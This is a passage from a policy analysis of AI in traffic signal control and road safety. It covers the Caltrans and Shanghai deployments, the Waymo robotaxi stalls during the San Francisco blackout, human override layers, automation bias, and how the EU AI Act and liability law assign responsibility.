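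The second platform can affect who gets protection first, though over months or years, because a crossing it flags may get improvements long before one it misses. According to State of California's *Vulnerable roadway users safety project*, most of the state's safety work has begun only after crashes. Caltrans hopes to find dangerous places earlier by adding data such as pedestrian and cyclist counts, school and hospital locations, and demographic measures.

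The award page calls the platforms production systems, but they may be less established than that. *Innovations in Transportation* (Taylor and Preston, 2025), a memo to the California Transportation Commission, said in October 2025 that Caltrans was piloting both projects, although the first had supposedly been in service for two months by then. The State of California's undated web page *Traffic mobility insights project* also describes a test.

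NASCIO reports that staff review every output of Road Safety Insights before it informs a decision. In the platform's first two weeks, engineers in all 12 Caltrans districts used it to generate 560 draft digests for safety investigations. Each digest used to take 20 to 30 hours to compile by hand, so the platform saved an estimated 11,200 to 16,800 hours of work. These figures are self-reported.

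Over ten working days, 560 drafts come to about 47 per district, or nearly five a day. One engineer per district, working on nothing else, could spend about an hour and 40 minutes on each. That is enough time to look up the cited standards and compare the draft with a map and the crash records, but far too little to recompile the digest.

The estimate of hours saved multiplies 560 digests by the full time each one used to take, so it leaves no time for review. Two hours of checking per draft would total 1,120 hours and reduce the saving by only 7% to 10%, so Caltrans could review every draft carefully and still save most of the time. It is unclear whether it does, because the award page doesn't report how long engineers spent on each draft or how many drafts they corrected or rejected. Even if the page reported a rejection rate near zero, that could mean either that the drafts were excellent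 or that the reviewers were inattentive.

Engineers also don't have to approve a draft on the day the platform writes it. If too many arrive at once, reviews take longer, but the delay doesn't hold up traffic.

Engineers who review every output can correct a draft that misdescribes a dangerous crossing, but they have nothing to correct if the platform never flags the crossing. Caltrans could look for such omissions by having engineers investigate a few randomly chosen places without the platform and comparing their findings with the platform's.

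### Shanghai: a model that changes the lights

Shanghai's traffic police began testing a "congestion-control large model" in March 2025. In January 2026, Shanghai Observer's *AI takes the wheel in Shanghai's traffic battle* (2026) reported that the model covered 360 junctions, that average speeds there had risen by 12.9%, and that the police planned to reach 1,800 junctions by the end of October.

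Whether the model acts or only recommends depends on the task. Pan (2026), in *AI“接管”红绿灯,平均车速提升12.9%*, an article for the newspaper *IT Times*, describes how it uses cameras to deal with spillback, when vehicles that can't leave a junction block the cross street. An older program raised an alarm whenever vehicles stood too long inside a marked box, so it often gave false alarms when drivers were giving way to pedestrians. The police trained the new model on more than 6,000 sets of labelled traffic images with written questions and answers, and they report that 96.7% of its spillback judgements are now correct.

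The model then picks one of four tactics for spillback. It can hold back traffic heading for the blocked junction, release some of the queue before holding traffic back, hold traffic back before releasing the queue, or do nothing if the blockage seems likely to clear by itself. If it picks any of the first three, its commands go through the city's control platform to the junction's signal controller with no human step. In Xinhua's *疏通城市“经络”，“AI”这样缓解超大城市拥堵* (2026), a police official also calls the model's signal adjustments fully automatic.

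For larger changes, the system makes recommendations and the police decide whether to adopt them. Zhou (2026), in *上海公安通过科技赋能精细分配通行资源 智能体治堵为“车多路少”开良方*, describes a junction in the Wujiaochang shopping district where the system traced congestion partly to a narrow cycle lane. It proposed widening the lane and showing right-turning drivers a red light whenever the queue of bicycles gets long. After the police made the changes, alerts about conflicts between motor vehicles and bicycles fell from over 300 each evening peak to just over 20. The new red light favours cyclists over drivers, and the police could consider that priority before it took effect.

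The planned expansion went ahead, and Zhou reported on 5 December 2026 that the system had reached more than 1,800 junctions. Zhou did not say whether the police had met the October deadline. The table shows the reported rise in average speed at each stage.

| Report | Junctions covered | Single junctions | Main roads | Areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 360 | 12.9% | not given | not given |
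| July 2026 | over 1,200 | 4.1% | 14.3% | 12.0% |
| December 2026 | over 1,800 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 10.6% |

The figures for single junctions are hard to reconcile. If the first 360 kept their 12.9% gain, the other 840 in the July figure must have gained only about 0.3% on average. If those 1,200 junctions then stayed at an average of 4.1%, the 600 added by December must have gained about 27%. A change in the method or the baseline seems more likely than either, but the reports don't explain one. Yang (2026), in a Shanghai newspaper, gives the speeds behind the 12.9% figure as 21.87 and 24.53 km/h, an increase of only 12.2%.

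The speeds come from an outside navigation company, which is better than relying on the police's own sensors. But the reports don't compare these junctions with similar ones that lacked the model. The police began with badly congested places, where traffic is likely to improve somewhat after an unusually bad period even without the model. Average vehicle speed is also the proxy that led a simulated controller to block an on-ramp, and it doesn't measure how long pedestrians waited.

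### Up to 3,600 choices a minute

Suppose a model chooses a phase at every junction every 30 seconds, as often as EvoSignal's program makes a decision. It would make 720 choices a minute at 360 junctions and 3,600 a minute at 1,800. The table shows how many officers would have to work without a break to check every choice, if each check takes 10 seconds.

| Junctions | Choices a minute | Officers to check all | Officers to check 10% | Officers to check 1% |
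|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 720 | 120 | 12 | 1.2 |
| 1,800 | 3,600 | 600 | 60 | 6 |

Officers could not approve every choice. Covering just one shift would take 600 of them, and each would have 10 seconds to judge a junction they might never have seen, while traffic waited.

The true load in Shanghai must be lower, because the model deals with spillback and sometimes decides to do nothing. People's Daily Online's *北京の交差点19ヶ所にAI搭載の信号機投入 渋滞指数が約19％下降* (2026) reports that a smaller AI system in Beijing, covering 19 junctions in the Haidian district, can produce about 200 sets of signal timings within 50 seconds. If it kept up that rate, checking every set for 10 seconds would take 40 people, or about two per junction.

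The practical alternative is to approve the rules in advance and have people review only the exceptions, such as choices the model makes with low confidence. By the table's figures, six officers could do this for 1,800 junctions if 1% of choices needed review. But one storm can lower the model's confidence at hundreds of junctions at once. If 10% of choices need review, the six officers receive ten times as many cases as they can handle.

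### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of the city. The traffic lights were dark, but the failure was in how Waymo handled requests for help from its self-driving taxis, not in signal control.

Waymo designed its vehicles to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Occasionally, a vehicle also requests confirmation from a remote employee that it can go. Waymo writes in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the San Francisco blackout, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Some vehicles waited for an answer and added to the congestion.

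Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes during the blackout and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, one of them at the substation, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a March 2026 public hearing. The summary puts the number of stalled robotaxis at over 1,500, but The Voice of San Francisco reports 1,593 stoppages among just over 800 vehicles that entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., so some vehicles stalled more than once.

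The staff could probably have handled the requests if they had arrived evenly over the 11 hours. Even if every one of the 7,000 crossings had produced a request, there would have been about 11 a minute. At two minutes per request, about 21 employees would have been busy at any moment. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that about 70 are available at any given time. If that figure is right, peaks in requests must have caused the trouble.

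KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) instead reports that Waymo has 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles across the country. If 70 is the whole workforce and they work in three equal shifts, only about 23 would be on duty at a time, with hardly anyone to spare for other cities. At the hearing, Waymo declined to give the ratio of remote operators to vehicles.

A peak in requests can cause long waits even with 70 people on duty. If each person handles a request in two minutes, together they clear 35 a minute and can keep up with 30 a minute. But if 50 a minute arrive for half an hour, the backlog grows by 15 every minute and reaches 450, and the last vehicle in line waits almost 13 minutes.

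Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, noted that some of the waiting robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff might therefore have needed to move certain vehicles first, which is difficult if they see only one vehicle per request.

The cause of the failure is partly disputed. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. CBS News reports that mobile data service also failed, so vehicles lost contact with their base. Waymo doesn't mention this in its account. If the CBS report is correct, extra staff would not have helped the vehicles that couldn't reach them.

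Waymo responded to the blackout by making its vehicles less dependent on human help. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director explains that the company can now notify its vehicles of a regional outage, after which they no longer need remote assistance at dark signals. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, had argued in a Reuters report, Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

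The better remedy depends on how often the human check catches a real mistake. If remote staff almost always confirmed the vehicle's plan, the check mostly added delay. If they regularly stopped vehicles from pulling out in front of someone, removing the check in a blackout is dangerous, because that is when junctions are most confusing. Waymo presumably knows how often its staff rejected the vehicle's plan, and regulators should ask for that figure.

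A taxi that stops to wait for an answer blocks the road, but a signal controller can run an ordinary timing plan while it waits. Any system that sends doubtful cases to people should have a default like this, so that an unanswered request does little harm.

### Overruling a signal, layer by layer

Several layers of equipment and people can overrule a model that controls a traffic signal. Some of these layers act without a human decision, but they affect how much is left for a human to fix.

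The conflict monitor is the last electronic defence. It sits in the roadside cabinet, separate from the controller, and measures the electricity going to the lamps. If two conflicting movements both have a green for about half a second, it disconnects the controller and sets the lights flashing, whether a clock, an engineer or a language model caused the mistake. In the United States, drivers on every approach then usually see flashing red and treat the junction as an all-way stop. Traffic is slow while the lights flash, which normally continues until a technician resets the monitor.

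Fixed limits, such as the minimum green, the pedestrian crossing time and any maximum wait, apply before a command reaches the lamps. As with the action filter described earlier, the code that enforces them should be outside the model's control.

If the model crashes or the connection fails, and the controller receives no valid command for a set time, say two minutes, it switches to a fallback plan stored in the cabinet. This keeps the junction running, but it restores whatever priorities the stored timings contain. If engineers last counted traffic before a new school opened, the children may get the short crossing time set for a quiet street. Somebody has to keep the fallback plan up to date, even if it runs only a few hours a year.

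An operator in the control room can return one junction or a whole district to stored plans, or impose a special plan for an evacuation. Operators can see problems that cross several junctions, which none of the roadside equipment can detect. But they can also make congestion worse, because the Shanghai model coordinates groups of junctions and an operator who lengthens one green light may send more vehicles into a street that is already full.

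Finally, a police officer at the junction can switch the signal to manual control and step through the phases, or direct traffic by hand. Drivers must then follow the officer instead of the lights. Waymo notes that police had to direct traffic at junctions in San Francisco. In a power cut, the electronic layers stop working unless the cabinet has a battery. Traffic then depends on the police and the rule that drivers must treat a dark signal as a four-way stop.

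Suppose a model keeps giving priority to the road to a hospital while pedestrians at the crossing have waited four minutes. The conflict monitor doesn't intervene because no conflicting signals are green at the same time. The fixed limits help only if they include a maximum wait for pedestrians. The fallback plan stays off because the model is working. An operator will notice only if the screen shows how long pedestrians have waited, while an officer at the kerb would see the crowd. The automatic layers are good at preventing crashes and handling breakdowns, but a bad priority that breaks no fixed rule remains until a person notices it.

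### Automation bias and fading skill

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice, may keep people from noticing mistakes even when the information is in front of them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested for it with a simulated flight task in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Participants with a computer aid that was usually right missed more of the events it failed to point out than participants without one. They also sometimes followed its wrong advice, even though it contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

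A very accurate system can make this worse because reviewers find so few errors. At the 96.7% accuracy reported in Shanghai, an officer who checked 30 spillback alarms would find about one mistake. An officer who accepted all 30 without looking would still be right about 29 times and would finish sooner. For the same reason, the saving in staff time reported for Traffic-R1 could come from better plans or from lighter checking.

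A traffic agency could test its human review by having supervisors slip 20 faulty plans into a month's drafts. If reviewers caught 18, the review would be working well. If they caught six, the agency could still truthfully say that "staff review every output," but most of the faulty plans would have passed. Supervisors would have to withdraw the missed plans before they reached the street. Neither Caltrans nor the Shanghai police appear to have published such a test.

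Operators can also lose skills they no longer use. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. Without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may explain part of the drop, and performing a colonoscopy is very different from running a junction.

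Shanghai's police could suffer a similar loss, though no data show that they have. A veteran officer told Xinhua that most of the force used to spend the morning peak at congested spots, adjusting the lights by hand and rushing to wherever traffic was worst. Officers now have more time for crashes, enforcement and difficult situations. The old routine was exhausting, and because it treated one junction at a time, it may not have managed traffic very well.

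But officers also learned how a junction behaves from that routine. Pan describes a cycle in which experienced officers turn their knowledge into training material, the model applies it, and the officers use the results to improve the model. Officers who join in 2030 may never have cleared a spillback by hand, so they would have less knowledge to train the model with or to rely on if it failed.

### What makes an override real

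An override needs authority, information, time and practice, and a lack of any one can make it useless.

The person on duty needs the authority to return a junction to its stored plan without first calling a manager or the supplier. San Francisco's firefighters could ask Waymo to move a stalled vehicle, but KQED reports that they couldn't always reach the company, and that its remote operators sometimes couldn't move the vehicle. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The city got through quickly only when the mayor personally contacted Waymo's executives, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A legal duty of human oversight, such as the one in the EU AI Act, helps only if it gives this authority to someone on duty. Operators also need to know that they won't be blamed whenever a queue grows after an override, or they won't use that authority.

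Human reviewers need to see what the model leaves out. A screen that showed only average speeds would make the hospital junction look like a success while pedestrians were still waiting. A better screen would show the longest current wait for each group of road users, the model's last few choices and any limit it had reached. It would also show neighbouring junctions, since the people who handled Waymo's requests may have lacked this view.

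A human override can come too late to stop the mistake that prompted it. Suppose a model starts a bad 30-second phase. An alarm appears after 10 seconds, the operator takes another 20 to understand it, and the command takes 5 more to arrive. The override comes 5 seconds after the phase has ended, so it can prevent only the next bad phase. The conflict monitor and the fixed limits therefore have to handle mistakes that could kill someone the first time. Human overrides are better suited to mistakes that do harm through repetition, as unfair waits usually do.

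From July 2026, a California law requires operators of self-driving vehicles to let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds. The 53 minutes on hold were more than 100 times that limit. A city could set the same requirement for a company that supplies its signal control and fine it for missing the deadline.

Practice is the easiest of the four to neglect, because on most days nobody needs it. Operators could run a few junctions by hand each month, or rehearse on a simulated copy of the network if manual control would disrupt traffic too much. The rehearsal should include many failures at once. If a team can correct one faulty junction in two minutes but needs an hour and a half for 50, its override works for isolated faults, but the city still needs a plan for a blackout.

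## The EU AI Act: who answers for a traffic-light decision

From 2 December 2027, European law will require some cities to give a trained person the authority to intervene in the AI that runs their traffic signals. The rule is part of the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation whose duties mostly concern "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, and point 2 includes safety components in the management and operation of road traffic.

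The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 by 16 months, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. Only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Cities may have longer to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending articles, gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities' systems already in service when the duties begin, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner.

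### When a signal system is high-risk

The most detailed guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). One of its examples of a high-risk system is AI that monitors road traffic and adjusts the lights in response. Another is a control system that exchanges data with road users and can prioritize some over others. The Commission classes this second system as high-risk because a malfunction could cause crashes or gridlock, or delay an ambulance. It doesn't mention whether the ranking is fair.

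Two of its examples fall outside the category. One is a platform that analyses live traffic to improve flow but doesn't itself trigger any change on the street. The other predicts when equipment will need maintenance and is one of several precautions.

Applied to systems described earlier, the draft would give roughly these results if a European city covered by the rules used them.

| System | What the model does | Likely class |
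|---|---|---|
| Traffic-R1, as tested in simulation | Chooses each phase | High-risk |
| Virtual Traffic Police | Changes the settings of a conventional controller | High-risk, because linked parts count as one system |
| Chat2SPaT, and Traffic-R1 as used in China | Drafts plans for staff to approve | Unclear |
| Road Safety Insights | Points engineers to dangerous places | Probably outside |

The unclear cases are those in which an engineer approves the model's output before it reaches the lights. The Commission states that human involvement doesn't change a system's class, and that a supplier can't escape the duties just by adding a human check, even though the engineer's approval seems to break the direct link between the model and the lights. The Act exempts some purely preparatory tasks. Extracting the order of phases from an engineer's note might qualify, but writing a complete signal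 plan is harder to describe as preparatory, because a mistake the engineer missed could put cars and pedestrians on the same crossing at the same time.

The guidelines are not final. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still called them a draft on 12 November, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page also calls them a draft, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, reports that the Commission has promised one by the end of the year. Even the final version won't be binding; the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

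### Three ways out of the category

A supplier could try to avoid the duties by arguing that its controller isn't a safety component, a definition the Digital Omnibus changed after the draft appeared. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely to optimise performance don't qualify unless their failure would be dangerous. The supplier decides the purpose, so it could sell its controller as a tool for smoother traffic. The controller could still qualify, however, because a failure that made it pick the wrong phase could hurt someone.

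The supplier could also argue that the model isn't a safety component because other equipment could prevent the harm. The Commission wants regulators to consider such backups, and traffic signals have them, including the conflict monitor and any limits that ordinary code enforces. A city that follows good engineering practice would therefore strengthen the supplier's argument, and the legal duties on logs and oversight might not apply to its model. But the argument is weakened because neither backup stops a model from causing gridlock that traps an ambulance.

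The third exit depends on who uses the system. Under the draft, a signal system is high-risk only if its user is a "critical entity", an organisation that a member state has designated as essential under a separate 2022 directive. The draft also excludes public bodies for which traffic management isn't an essential part of their general activity. A city that runs schools, parks and housing could argue that signals are a minor part of its work. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same system is not high-risk when an organisation without critical entity status uses it, so a controller could be subject to the high-risk duties in one city but not in another.

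Designated organisations don't have to reveal their status to suppliers. The Commission suggests that a supplier can meet the high-risk standard anyway, or that the city can require it in the contract. That helps the supplier and the city, but someone injured at the junction may have no easy way to learn which rules applied.

This condition is also the easiest part of the draft to challenge. Point 2 uses the word "critical" for "digital infrastructure" but not for road traffic, so a court could read the Act as covering signals on any public road. However, the heading above the list is "Critical infrastructure", which favours the Commission's reading.

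### One crossing, four parties

Suppose a city that the rules cover buys a controller from a signal company, which built it on another firm's general-purpose language model. At one crossing on a 24-metre-wide road, people normally have 27 seconds to finish crossing after the walk signal ends, and the cars start 5 seconds later. One congested evening, the model cuts the 27 seconds to 20, which its settings allow. A man steps off the kerb just as the walk signal ends and walks at 0.75 metres per second. He needs 32 seconds to cross, so the normal timing would have been just enough. Instead, the cars start after 25 seconds, when he has more than 5 metres to go, and one hits him.

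The model's maker has the lightest duties of the four parties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that makers of general-purpose models have had to maintain technical documentation since August 2025. The Act also requires them to tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. For a high-risk system, the maker and the signal company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs, and the Digital Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. The duty also covers free, openly licensed general-purpose models, though it's hard to see how a small signal company that downloads one would get its maker to sign an agreement.

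The signal company is the "provider" of the high-risk system and has most of the obligations. Article 9 requires it to manage risks for as long as the system is in use, which means identifying foreseeable dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights, reducing them and testing the result. The danger to slow walkers at a crossing is easy to foresee, so a regulator would want to know why the company let the model go down to 20 seconds, and whether it had tested that setting with people who walk at 0.75 metres per second. Before the sale, the company has to confirm that the system meets the Act's requirements. For signals, it does this without an outside inspector.

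Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically, so the change from 27 seconds to 20 should be in the log, though the log would not prove why the model made it. The company and the city must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months may be too short, since an injured person normally has three years to bring a product liability claim.

Under Article 14, the company must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. The system should also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. In this example, the design would not meet the requirement if the control room's screen didn't show that the crossing time had changed.

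The city is the "deployer", the organisation that uses the system. Article 26 requires it to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the city controls the input data, it must ensure they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. Arguably, vehicle counts alone fail this requirement at a junction that thousands of people cross on foot. Once the city learns of the crash, it must immediately inform the signal company and the regulator. The company then has up to 15 days to file its own report, or 10 if the man dies.

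A city would remain a deployer even if it hired a contractor to run its control room. The Commission's final guidelines on another part of the Act, as summarised in Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), describe a deployer as whoever takes responsibility for deciding to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control. The definition is the same throughout the Act. The contractor might become a deployer too if it made real choices about the system's use.

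The operator on duty has no separate legal role under the Act. Article 26 requires the city to provide an operator who can act, but whether that person can override the system in time depends on practical conditions. If the city made one person oversee hundreds of junctions without showing them the crossing times, the city would be responsible for the failure.

National regulators would enforce these rules. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems whose developer also made the underlying model, but the Digital Omnibus excludes critical infrastructure from the office's remit. Each member state also decides how far regulators may fine public authorities, so in some countries the signal company could be fined for its part in the crash while the city was not.

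### When the city changes the system

These roles can shift. If the city rather than the company had made the 20-second setting possible, the city's role would depend on how it did so.

| What the city did | Its role afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chose 20 seconds from a range in the company's instructions | Deployer |
| Removed a 27-second minimum that the company had built in | Probably provider |
| Connected an analytics tool or a general chatbot to the lights | Provider |

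Article 25 makes the city a provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider's assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. The city also becomes a provider if it takes an AI system that wasn't high-risk and gives it a new purpose that makes it so. The city then takes over the duties of risk management, documentation and assessment, and the original company is no longer the provider of that system.

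Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the original company has to share its technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the new provider access for testing. It has none of these duties if it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave a city with all of a provider's duties and little of the information it needs to perform them.

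Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, note that a contract term against high-risk use is not enough by itself if other materials suggest that the supplier intended such use. A company whose brochure shows its chatbot controlling a junction would therefore have trouble relying on such a term.

Changing a few words in a prompt is harder to classify. Suppose the city adds "put the hospital road first" to the model's instructions, which changes the priority rule but not the software. If the company planned for cities to write such instructions and tested a range of them, the city probably remains a deployer. Otherwise, the new instruction might count as a substantial modification. A careful city would ask for a list of permitted changes before signing the contract, though a careful company would probably keep it short.

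### Safety without a fairness assessment

The Act offers much less to people who are not hit but have to wait four minutes at the same crossing every evening because the model favours the main road.

Article 27 requires public bodies to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they use it. Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation when a decision based on such a system significantly affects them. Both articles exempt the systems in point 2 of Annex III, which include traffic signals. The Digital Omnibus changed only how organisations carry out the Article 27 assessment and did not change Article 86, so both exemptions remain.

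Pedestrians probably lose little without the right to an explanation. A four-minute wait is annoying, but a court would be unlikely to find that a single wait affected a person as significantly as the article requires. Lawmakers also understandably didn't want cities to have to write to every driver stopped at a red light.

The missing assessment matters more, because it would have required the city to state which groups its system affects, what harms each might suffer and how people could complain. A city that had to write down "pedestrians, including people who walk slowly" would have had a reason to find out how long they wait. The Act doesn't stop a city from doing the assessment voluntarily, and a table of each group's waiting times would cover much of it.

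The rules for signals do offer some protection against unfairness. Article 9 still obliges the supplier to consider risks to fundamental rights, and laws against discrimination apply to cities whatever software they use. Those laws might help if the waits mainly affected disabled people, for instance because the push button was out of reach. But the supplier doesn't know the neighbourhood, and the organisation that does has no duty to assess those risks. Suppliers also register signal systems nationally instead of in the Act's public EU database, so residents may find it harder to learn that a model is in use.

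The European Commission likewise states in its draft guidelines that a component designed only to prevent infringements of rights is not a safety component, because the harm must be physical. A program that only enforced a maximum wait for pedestrians would therefore fall outside the category, unless long waits led people to cross on red and risk injury.

Conventional traffic signals have the same gap. A fixed-time plan that kept pedestrians waiting five minutes would fall outside the Act altogether, because a timetable written by an engineer isn't an AI system. But a city that buys a new system has to set its priorities again anyway, and an assessment costs least at that point.

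### Who pays for an injury

Under the Act, the man on the crossing can complain to the regulator, which can order changes or impose fines, but he has to rely on other laws for compensation.

His claim against the signal company would come under the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product. He would have to prove that the controller was defective, that he suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety people are entitled to expect.

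Proving a defect in a neural network would be difficult, but the directive eases the burden. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, so a breach of the AI Act's safety requirements could help the man win his case. For almost a year, however, the directive will apply to new controllers while the Act's high-risk duties do not, and a claimant in that period will have to rely on another safety rule.

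If the signal company and the model's maker are both liable, the man can claim the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost between them. The city would normally be outside the directive because it didn't make the product. It could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the controller without the company's involvement and put it back into service.

The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. It doesn't cover lost time, so the people who wait four minutes every evening have no claim under it.

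National law determines whether the city itself has to pay. In 1986 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia owe compensation, even without fault, if a faulty signal shows green to conflicting traffic. That ruling fits a broken controller better than this one, which did what its settings allowed. The man would more likely have to show that officials breached a duty by allowing only 20 seconds.

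In California, by contrast, a public body is liable for an injury only where a statute provides for it, and the main statute for streets covers dangerous conditions of public property. Public employees are immune for decisions that the law leaves to their discretion, and their employers usually are too. In Johnson v. State of California (1968), the state's Supreme Court limited this immunity to basic policy decisions, so carrying out a policy carelessly can still lead to liability.

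A second immunity covers the design of public property. If a council or an authorised employee approved a plan in advance, and a reasonable official could have approved it, the public body isn't liable for injuries the plan causes. The protection can lapse if a change in physical conditions makes the plan dangerous and the body knows this but doesn't act in time.

If the man had been hit in California, the city's defence would depend on what somebody had approved. If an engineer had studied the crossing and signed a plan for 20 seconds, the city might well have been immune. But no official chose 20 seconds that evening. The city could argue that approving a range of 20 to 27 seconds covered every value in it, and the man could reply that nobody had considered whether 20 was safe for slow walkers. Courts would have to decide how far approval of a system covers its later decisions.

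This kind of immunity has a real justification. Every signal plan puts somebody at slightly greater risk, and a city that faced a lawsuit over each one might set its timings to please judges. But immunity means that injured people may get nothing even if the plan was poor. It also gives a city a strong reason to have a named official approve the priority rule, since an unapproved rule isn't protected as a design.

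### Many parties and one named authority

Everyone involved in the crossing accident could have an excuse. The model's maker never intended its product for traffic signals. The signal company left the choice of crossing time to the city, the city stayed within the instructions, and the operator had hundreds of other junctions to watch. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). When many people contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

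A learning system also contributes to the decision, but nobody can blame it. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that the makers and operators of learning machines can't always predict what the machines will do, and that it seems unfair to hold people responsible for what they can't control. If nobody else accepts the blame, it may fall on the operator. Madeleine Clare Elish, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology.

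The legal duties reduce this problem for injuries. The AI Act gives each organisation its own tasks, and joint liability means the injured man doesn't have to work out how the companies should share the blame. The duties do much less for the people who wait four minutes, because each party can perform all its duties without anyone taking responsibility for the priority rule.

A public authority can take that responsibility by formally adopting the rule before the system goes into service. The rule would state the weight given to each group's time, the longest acceptable wait and the walking speed that crossings must allow for. It would also state what the model may change and within what limits, and name the office that answers for the results. Whoever chooses the weights can sign the document, though who that should be is a separate question.

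Matthias's objection is much weaker here. The authority can be responsible for the rule without predicting each phase, just as a hospital's managers can answer for its admissions policy without meeting every patient. The authority chose to use a system that it couldn't fully predict, and it could have set narrower limits.

A stronger objection is that the named office might take the blame without real control. An official who can't inspect the model, read its logs or end the contract is in much the same position as Elish's operator. The written agreement that Article 25 requires gives the signal company access to information from the model's maker, but gives the city nothing directly. The city would have to secure its own rights to logs, tests and settings in the purchase contract.

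The rule will also have gaps, and a language model will fill them in ways the authority never discussed. The authority could require the model to keep the normal signal timing in any situation the rule doesn't cover and to record the case for review. That would sometimes be inefficient, but the authority would then be answering for choices it had made.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code has certain developers of general-purpose models assign four responsibilities for managing systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The code doesn't apply to cities, but the same division would suit them. A council committee could oversee the priority rule, the head of traffic could own it, the control room could monitor it, and an outside auditor could check their work. If pedestrians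 still waited four minutes, the head of traffic would have to explain why or change the rule.
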